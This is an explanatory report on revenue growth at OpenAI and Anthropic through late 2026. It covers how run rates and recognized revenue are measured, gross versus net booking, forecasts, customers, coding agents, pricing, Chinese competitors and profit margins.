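# Revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

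## How fast has revenue grown, and how is it measured?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than a billion weekly users. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, sells a family of models called Claude. Many customers of both companies pay a fixed monthly subscription, while software developers and larger businesses mostly pay by the token. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and these customers pay for both the text they send and the text the model writes back. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives the late-2026 price of the model Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, summarizing a 100,000-token report in 5,000 tokens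 costs 50 cents, of which 40 cents is for the input and 10 cents is for the output.

OpenAI and Anthropic receive a large share of what customers spend on generative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI article, cites an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the whole industry in June 2026. It puts each of the other companies that mainly develop models at under $1 billion a year. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled every year since 2023.

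### How the companies count

Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $100 of it each month, or $300 by the end of March.

Run rate is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually the latest month's revenue times twelve. For a fast-growing company, it can far exceed the revenue recognized over the year. A company whose monthly sales climb steadily from $10 million in January to $120 million in December recognizes $780 million for the year but ends it with a run rate of $1.44 billion. Anthropic had a similar gap in 2025, when it recognized about $4.6 billion and finished the year at a run rate of about $9 billion.

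Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying fees for metered use over the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). For example, $100 million of metered use and $20 million of monthly subscriptions would give $1.3 billion plus $240 million, or $1.54 billion. OpenAI uses a similar method, combining income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

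Metered use is the least reliable part of both formulas because customers can cut it at any time. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) cites an Axios story about a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its staff. Multiplied by twelve, that month's spending would add $6 billion to run rate. Anthropic cautions in its filing that run rate is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified the figure and that holidays can affect it. The figure can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its rules. Anthropic estimates, according to Sacra, that such customers contributed 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

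The companies also differ in how they record sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Under gross booking, the lab records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while under net booking it records $80 of revenue. The lab has $80 left either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross booking. Anthropic books gross, while OpenAI books net on certain partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. A company that does both is the "principal" in the sale and can book gross. She adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, so neither lab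 is necessarily wrong.

### Run rates since 2022

Anthropic announced most of its run rates itself, usually while raising money. Willison lists the announcements from the first half of 2026, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists those from 2025. The only source for January 2024 is an investor's page, InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Most of OpenAI's figures come from press reports of what it told investors, such as PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) and, for September 2026, a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. Epoch AI compiles the older OpenAI figures in a public database.

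| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (full-year revenue) | $28 million or $200 million | – | You and Bye for the lower figure |
| End of 2023 | about $2 billion | about $0.09 billion | Epoch AI; InterCapital |
| End of 2024 | about $6 billion | about $1 billion | You and Bye; InterCapital |
| August–September 2025 | $13 billion | over $5 billion | Epoch AI; AllMind |
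| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion | PYMNTS; Willison |
| February 2026 | – | $14 billion | Willison |
| April 2026 | – | over $30 billion | Willison |
| May 2026 | – | over $47 billion | Willison |
| End of July 2026 | – | about $65 billion | You and Bye |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | – | PYMNTS |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $71 billion | KSL; Ehsan |
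| End of October 2026 | – | about $81 billion | Ehsan |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – | Landymore |

Some of the figures in the table are less certain than they look. Sources disagree about OpenAI's 2022 revenue by a factor of seven. You and Bye cite $28 million, which includes the first month of ChatGPT, while other accounts give $200 million, so any growth multiple from 2022 to 2023 is close to meaningless. For the end of 2024, You and Bye give a combined total of $6.5 billion, which would put OpenAI nearer $5.5 billion than $6 billion. Ehsan calculated the $71 billion for Anthropic in September, while the $81 billion for October comes from Anthropic itself.

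### Recognized revenue in 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could not verify Anthropic's run rates. Willison argued in May that the company was unlikely to be lying, because false figures in a fundraising announcement would be securities fraud, but the writer Ed Zitron was very skeptical of the $30 billion claim. Anthropic then filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before its stock-market listing in November. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results.

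OpenAI has published nothing comparable. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, both rely on an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. The second-quarter figure below is calculated from the growth rate in those stories, and the first-quarter figure also comes from press reports.

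| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI | Growth on previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | about $5.7 billion | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | about $6.7 billion | about 18% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | about $10 billion | nearly 50% |

The filing supports Anthropic's earlier announcements. Run rates of $9 billion, $14 billion and $30 billion correspond to monthly sales of roughly $0.75 billion, $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion. If sales rose through those levels during the first quarter, they would total about $4.7 billion, which is what Anthropic booked. Its second-quarter revenue annualizes to $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it announced in May. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, between the run rates for July and September. Zitron's doubt about the $30 billion figure therefore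 looks mistaken.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its quarterly growth rate fell from 144% to 47%. Sustained for a year, the first rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the second by a little under 5. OpenAI's quarterly growth rate rose from about 18% to nearly 50%, so the two companies grew at almost the same rate that quarter. Anthropic still added more revenue in the third quarter, $5.4 billion against about $3.3 billion at OpenAI.

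### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

On September 29, 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at about $50 billion, and Reuters, citing its own source, reported that OpenAI had told investors "almost $50 billion" for September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed the difference to accounting. Investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was OpenAI's revenue "grossed up" to Anthropic's method, which includes the money that cloud partners keep.

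Other numbers support this explanation. Mills's first story reported that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, which implies a starting point of about $41 billion on the grossed-up basis. Scaling that down by the same ratio of 70 to 50 gives $29 billion, close to OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue of $27 billion. The $70 billion figure later appeared with a different meaning in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach a $70 billion run rate by the end of the year.

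Anthropic would still lead OpenAI comfortably if it booked its revenue net. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that doing so would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. On the summer's figures of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, that would leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. On the September figures, Anthropic would have $64 billion to $67 billion against OpenAI's $50 billion, and its third-quarter recognized revenue would be $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion.

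But if OpenAI's revenue is converted to gross booking instead, Anthropic's lead at the end of September almost disappears, with about $71 billion for Anthropic and nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. The two conversions give different results because partners seem to keep far more of what OpenAI's customers pay, about $20 billion a year, compared with $4 billion to $7 billion for Anthropic. Net booking is the better guide to what each lab has available to spend, while gross booking is closer to what customers will pay for its models. A month later, Anthropic had reached $81 billion and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, which put Anthropic ahead on either measure.

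### Epoch AI's growth fits and its overtaking forecast

Epoch AI has made the most systematic attempt to measure the trend. It gathers company statements and press reports, rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely" according to its source, and fits exponential curves, which assume that revenue multiplies by the same factor every year. Epoch AI has commercial ties to both labs, which its update (You and Bye) does not mention. Its inputs are public, though, and many of them can now be checked against Anthropic's filing.

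Epoch AI compared two models of OpenAI's revenue, one with a single growth rate and one whose growth rate changes once, using a statistical criterion that penalizes the second for its extra parameters. The second model still scored better, with the change at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year from March to December 2023 (90% interval 9.5 to 20) and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025 (3.0 to 3.4). Epoch AI expected OpenAI to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 if that trend continued, and it finished the year at about that level.

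In early 2026 Epoch AI used the same kind of fit to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It started each company's curve at the point where its run rate first reached $1 billion, and got 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. Two such curves meet after

t = ln(R_O / R_A) / ln(g_A / g_O)

years, where R is each company's current run rate and g its yearly growth factor. With the figures for the end of 2025, $20 billion and $9 billion, t comes to about 0.74 years, or late September 2026. Epoch AI's fit to all the data gave August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic had slowed to 7 times a year after July 2025. That version moved the crossing to December.

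Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's around the start of April, some four months before the central estimate and at a much lower level of revenue, though well inside the interval. Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion on April 6, and You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of March, which leaves about $25 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI's figures were grossed up by 40% in the spring too, the crossing came closer to May. The variant with a slowdown missed by more, even though it had done better in the statistical test. Anthropic more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter, which nothing in the earlier data suggested.

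The companies' own plans were less accurate, at least for Anthropic. According to investor reporting cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, and Anthropic projected 4 times or less. Anthropic's run rate had reached 9 times its start-of-year level by the end of October, and OpenAI's had reached 2.5 times by the end of November.

Outside forecasters also underestimated revenue. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have predicted well across many subjects, had expected the two labs to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the labs reached $100 billion in July. Across all the forecasts he scored, AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company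 leaders were slightly too optimistic, though Anthropic's revenue projection was not.

### One jump or several?

The combined revenue series from You and Bye rises from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Revenue grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at a pace of 7.5 times a year in 2026. Growth normally slows as a company gets larger, so the acceleration needs explaining, and they offer two possible explanations.

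The jump in revenue growth may have been a one-off. Coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks on their own, became good enough for everyday work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and customers rushed to buy them. OpenAI had a similar jump earlier, when the launch of ChatGPT and then the more capable GPT-4 took its revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023. Its growth then slowed, with revenue about tripling each year.

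Alternatively, each large improvement in ability may open a new market, which then takes its own time to adopt the technology. Agents that can manage large projects, or do office work outside programming, would then cause another jump in revenue. Which reading is right depends on how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from existing models reaching more people, because the spread of any given product slows after a few years. In either case, revenue cannot keep tripling every year for very long. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" by their own description, that at that rate AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

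Growth within 2026 already appeared to be slowing in August, and later figures strengthen that suspicion. At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was $50 billion, for a total of $131 billion. The earlier total was $105 billion. If that figure dates from the end of July, the combined run rate has since grown at a pace of 2.4 times a year; if it dates from the middle of August, the pace is 2.9 times. Both are slower than any full year in the series. But growth was uneven. Anthropic's run rate rose about 9% over August and September together, then 14% in October alone, and because it is measured over a 28-day window, a single strong month can raise it substantially.

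OpenAI's stall is harder to dismiss as noise. Landymore cites Wall Street Journal sources who say the company's run rate at the end of November was the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. They blame the weak debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who have not increased their spending. If they are right, the stall fits the view that revenue follows model ability, since a disappointing model brought in little new money. But a market nearing saturation would look much the same from outside, and people close to a company may prefer to blame one product. OpenAI told the Journal that its advertising business is growing quickly and that it sees opportunities in cybersecurity.

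The stall in OpenAI's run rate will take a while to show in its recognized revenue. If the run rate stayed flat at $50 billion, the company would still recognize about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

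## Who pays, and for what?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same kinds of product, but in different proportions. Individuals and small teams mostly buy subscriptions with usage limits. Developers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token. Large businesses negotiate contracts that can combine subscriptions and API access, and many buy through a cloud provider such as Amazon, where they already have an account.

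A business can sign a contract without committing to spend much. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than the $11.6 billion it recognized in the second quarter.

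### OpenAI's shift toward businesses

Businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. In November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, announced that their share had reached half by the third quarter. She also said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer sales had grown 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Yang (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

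Friar's growth rates are consistent with OpenAI's reported totals. If business and consumer revenue were each $5 billion in the third quarter, those rates put them at $2.5 billion and about $4.2 billion in the second, which add up to the reported $6.7 billion. Businesses therefore supplied about three-quarters of the third quarter's growth. The March figure fits less well, because the same calculation puts the business share at only about 37% in the second quarter. Either some of these numbers are loosely rounded or OpenAI has changed what it counts as business revenue.

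Friar credited products for coding and cybersecurity, along with Dots, a platform for running AI agents inside companies. She also said Anthropic's success had persuaded her to sell through more cloud providers, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had restricted. She expects those sales to contribute strongly in 2027.

ChatGPT has more than 100 million subscribers among its 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 8% of users pay. Zhang's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* cites a report by The Information that put the share at about 5% in 2025. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users that August, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), so it would have had about 35 million subscribers. Most of the increase in the paying share came after March 2026, when OpenAI had 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, or under 6%.

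The new subscribers seem to pay less than the old ones. Consumer revenue of $5 billion a quarter from 100 million subscribers comes to about $17 a month each, or less if some of it isn't subscription income. The same calculation for the first quarter, with 50 million subscribers and consumer revenue of at most $3.4 billion (60% of $5.7 billion), gives up to $23. Some people subscribed late in the third quarter and had paid for only a few weeks, which lowers the recent average. Cheaper plans may account for the rest of the difference.

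Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from the 1.1 billion users who do not subscribe. According to Benzinga, Bloomberg named it as one cause of OpenAI's growth over the summer, but how much it brings in is unclear. Every dollar of yearly advertising revenue per free user would add $1.1 billion, or about 2% of OpenAI's run rate. Advertising would have to bring in about $18 a year per free user to match what OpenAI now earns from consumers. There is a small precedent at the Chinese developer MiniMax, where advertising in the companion app Talkie supplied 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

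### Anthropic's large customers

About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in first-half revenue, or 80%, came from customers who pay for the tokens they use. Subscriptions made up most or all of the remaining $3.2 billion. Most third-quarter revenue also came from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Much of this money comes from a few very large customers. In 2025 two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 the five largest together accounted for about 25% of the company's $33.2 billion in revenue. That is about $8.3 billion, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. None exceeded 10%, so Anthropic depends less on any one customer than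 it did in 2025.

In the twelve months to the end of September, about 250 customers each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million, and more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Existing customers account for most of Anthropic's growth. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total, after accounting for those who left. Third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times its level a year before. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who were buying in the autumn of 2025 provided nearly three-quarters of that revenue.

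Anthropic has not reduced its reliance on cloud partners. According to McEachran, they handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Booking these sales net of the partners' cut would lower Anthropic's total revenue by 6 to 10%, so the partners appear to keep roughly 13 to 21% of the sales they handle. They also rent computing power to Anthropic and sell competing services. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, compares their position to the one Microsoft once held over companies whose programs ran on Windows.

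### Why coding agents raise revenue per user

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. OpenAI's counterpart is Codex. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's revenue growth.

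An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because one request sets off many steps. At each step the model has to process the instructions, the code and the results so far, much of which it has already processed. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a chat with 500 tokens in and 500 out costs 1.2 cents. An agent that takes 50 steps, each with 40,000 tokens in and 500 out, would use 2 million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. That would cost $8.50, about 700 times as much as the chat. Labs charge less for text that a model has just processed, so the real bill would be lower. Even if all the input cost a tenth of the normal price, the task would cost $1.30, over 100 times as much as the chat.

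The lab collects this extra money only from customers who pay by the token. A subscriber pays the same fee until they reach the plan's limit and have to stop the agent or upgrade. Anthropic had a large metered business, so it was well placed to profit when agents became useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's revenue run rate at more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total. Businesses provided over half of it. The run rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, while the number of weekly users had doubled, so most of the growth came from new users rather than higher spending per user. Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was probably well above 18%, because other companies also buy Claude's tokens for their programming tools.

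Heavy users may still want much more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But those researchers do not pay for their use, so it is a poor guide to what a business would buy.

### Growing while prices fall

Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reported, citing the amended filing. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use and other changes must have added about $6 billion. Without the reductions, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

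Prices across the market fell faster. Leading American models became almost a quarter cheaper between mid-July and August, according to a token price index from the firm Silicon Data, as Chinese competitors won over customers such as DoorDash and Airbnb. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but kept the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged. According to Benzinga, Anthropic cancelled a Sonnet 5 price rise planned for September, and its new Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, its most capable model. The $600 million may not capture the effect of customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers what they pay per token even when list prices stay the same. The cuts also came partway through the third quarter, so their full effect would show up only in the fourth.

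Whether a price cut pays for itself depends on how much extra use it brings. If a lab cuts its price by a fraction c, revenue rises only when use grows by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − c).

After an 80% price cut, use has to grow fivefold to keep revenue the same, while after a 20% cut it has to grow by only 25%. The bank TD Cowen looked at traffic after OpenAI's cuts on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Use had jumped about 14-fold for Luna, whose price fell 80%, and about fivefold for Terra, whose price fell 20%. The bank estimated that revenue had risen 34% for Luna and 45% for Terra. These figures are inconsistent, because that much use at the new prices should have brought in 2.8 times the earlier revenue for Luna and four times for Terra. The usage figures may describe a peak and the revenue figures a longer period. Developers on OpenRouter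 can also switch models easily, so a large business with Claude or GPT built into its systems would probably respond less to a price cut.

Customers move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, and Kedrosky concludes that the company has to keep renewing its product just to hold its customers. He expects its ability to charge premium prices to decline sharply as competing models become more alike. That decline had not appeared by the third quarter, when the loss from lower prices was about a tenth of the gain from everything else. But Anthropic's reliance on new models leaves it exposed if one disappoints, because few customers have contracts that would keep them paying.

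### Counting the same money twice

Many people pay for Claude or GPT indirectly, by subscribing to a product from another company that buys tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI. A prominent example is Cursor, an AI code editor whose users can switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Some investors guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, according to a report by The Information that the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI relayed. The two largest customers together brought in about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's run rate was around $4 billion. Neither the filing nor the companies have confirmed the guess. If the guess is right, Anthropic's two largest customers were selling products that compete with Claude Code and could send their users to another lab's models.

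Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a month of Cursor, and Cursor spends $60 of it on Claude. Cursor records $100 of revenue and Anthropic records $60. Both figures are correct, but they add up to $160 when the customer spent only $100. If Anthropic spends $30 of its $60 renting computing power from Google, Google's cloud business records that $30 as revenue, and the total reaches $190.

The research firm Exponential View removed this kind of double counting from its June 2026 estimate of industry revenue, about $175 billion a year, which You and Bye cite. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew steadily between March and August, their combined run rate was near $90 billion at the end of June, about half the industry total. That share is approximate, partly because Anthropic books its cloud sales gross.

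### AI revenue at other companies

Google and Microsoft are hard to compare with the two labs because they sell AI alongside many other products. Their cloud businesses rent computing power to AI developers and resell Anthropic's models, and both companies add AI features to office software that customers were already buying. More than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses from January to September went on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch, and cloud providers received much of that money. Growth in a cloud company's "AI revenue" can therefore come from Anthropic's spending. A fair comparison would include only what customers pay for Google's Gemini models or for Microsoft's own AI products.

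According to You and Bye, Elon Musk's xAI had a run rate below $1 billion before SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it. That figure can be broadly compared with the labs' revenue, but newer figures may not be. Kahn reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power from SpaceXAI, so SpaceXAI's sales now include payments from a competitor.

The best comparison is with China. Six leading Chinese developers earn about $11 billion a year from AI, roughly a tenth of the $105 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. Zhang gives Epoch AI's estimates for each company as of September 2026:

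| Company | Yearly AI revenue | Comparable with OpenAI and Anthropic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | about $4 billion | Partly: mostly sales of access to models, without much of its other AI income |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion | Partly, for the same reason |
| Zhipu | about $1.8 billion | Mostly, though some comes from systems installed on customers' own premises |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion | Yes |
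| DeepSeek | about $1 billion | Yes |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | Yes, including consumer apps and advertising |

The research firm Rhodium Group separately reached almost the same total. It put the combined run rate of seven Chinese developers, the same six plus the video company Kuaishou, at $10.7 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Some of them are growing faster than Anthropic. Zhipu's run rate rose about 20-fold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

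Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models. The developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it. Zhipu released one model this way in late August 2026, and within a day 12 other companies were offering it on OpenRouter. Twenty days after release, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic there had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. At that rate, customers would be spending over $12 billion a year on them, more than the six Chinese developers earn together.

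## Does revenue cover the costs, and can it pay for more compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on computing power, or compute, than on anything else. Some of that money goes to developing new models and the rest to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Inference costs rise with use because every token takes chip time. Development costs depend on how ambitious the next model is.

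Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mostly inference. Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, including research. It excludes financing and valuation effects. A lab that earns $100 and spends $60 on inference, $20 on staff and marketing and $50 on research has a gross margin of 40% and an operating loss of $30.

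### What GPT-5 earned in four months

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), working with Exponential View, tried to work out whether a single model, GPT-5, had paid for itself. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so they counted all of the company's revenue from those four months, including revenue from older models. In March 2026, after feedback from people familiar with the matter, they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs.

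| GPT-5's four months | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

OpenAI's gross margin comes to about 30% (90% interval 25 to 45%), against 60 to 80% at a typical software company. After other running costs but before research, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a central estimate of a −5% margin (interval −30% to 10%). These figures exclude the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, reportedly about 20%. Including it would add $1.2 billion in costs and leave a clear loss.

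Free users account for much of OpenAI's low gross margin. In 2025, OpenAI brought in $13.1 billion. It spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying customers, according to a report by The Information that the study cites, and almost as much again on free users. Counting only paying customers, the gross margin was about 66%, which is normal for software.

GPT-5 clearly lost money once research is included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between releasing its earlier model o3 in April 2025 and launching GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 then earned $2 billion in gross profit, or 40% of that research spending.

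### Profitable models at a loss-making company

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, have argued that each model earns back what it cost to develop. They say each company as a whole loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger successor.

Suppose model A costs $1 billion to develop in the first year and brings in $2 billion, after inference costs, in the second. That year the company also spends $5 billion developing model B, so it loses $3 billion even though model A brought in twice what it cost to develop. Model B brings in $10 billion in the third year. The company makes a $10 billion profit that year if it doesn't develop another model, but loses $15 billion if it spends $25 billion on model C.

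More generally, let each model return m times its development cost, and let each generation cost g times as much as the one before. Ignoring other costs, the company's result in any year is

(m − g) × the development cost of the model now on sale.

Losses grow as long as g is larger than m. They end once development costs rise slowly enough, but only if m is above 1, because a company whose models return less than they cost will lose money even if it holds research spending flat. For GPT-5, Sevilla and colleagues' figures imply an m of about 0.4.

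That number depends heavily on how long a model sells. At $2 billion of gross profit every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover $5 billion, or about eight if revenue had kept growing at OpenAI's usual pace. OpenAI replaced it after four months, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Still, customers can move to the new model when OpenAI replaces an old one, so it is harsh to count GPT-5's income as ending in December.

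It also depends on which research costs are counted against the model. The $5 billion covers everything OpenAI's researchers did in those four months, including failed experiments and work that will help later models, but it leaves out the earlier research that GPT-5 was built on. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to decide which research to count.

Comparing one year's research spending with the next year's income avoids the problem. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research in 2025 and expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026. To earn the $15 billion back, it would need a gross margin of about 43% in 2026, which is higher than the 33% it reportedly achieved in 2025, but not drastically higher. By this measure, Amodei and Altman could turn out to be right about OpenAI's 2025 research.

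### The 2026 accounts

Anthropic's results for the second quarter of 2026 are stronger than Amodei's argument requires. The company made an operating profit of $974 million after paying for all its research, including research on models it had not yet released. In December 2025, its "optimistic" projection for the year was still a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI.

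Anthropic went from that profit to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic's figures below come from its filing. OpenAI's come from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and from the Financial Times. The Next Web relayed both in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

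| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating result | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion | – | about −$13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.2 billion | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

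Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and a charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, which came to $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Neither uses cash, but stock-based pay is still a cost to shareholders because it dilutes their stakes.

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice. Rijo quotes the company as saying that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it buys under multi-year contracts. A discount of about 11% on that compute would have erased the operating loss. The second quarter may have been unusually good because compute spending grew more slowly than revenue. Based on Sacra's compute figures, Anthropic's compute bill rose about 64% that quarter, while revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter the bill rose 78% and revenue 47%, so Anthropic was partly catching up with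 demand it already had.

Anthropic's business still looks much healthier than GPT-5's did. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, including compute for research. Even if all of that had gone to inference, 42% of revenue would have remained, or 32 to 36% after the cloud partners' share. GPT-5's margin was 30% before research costs.

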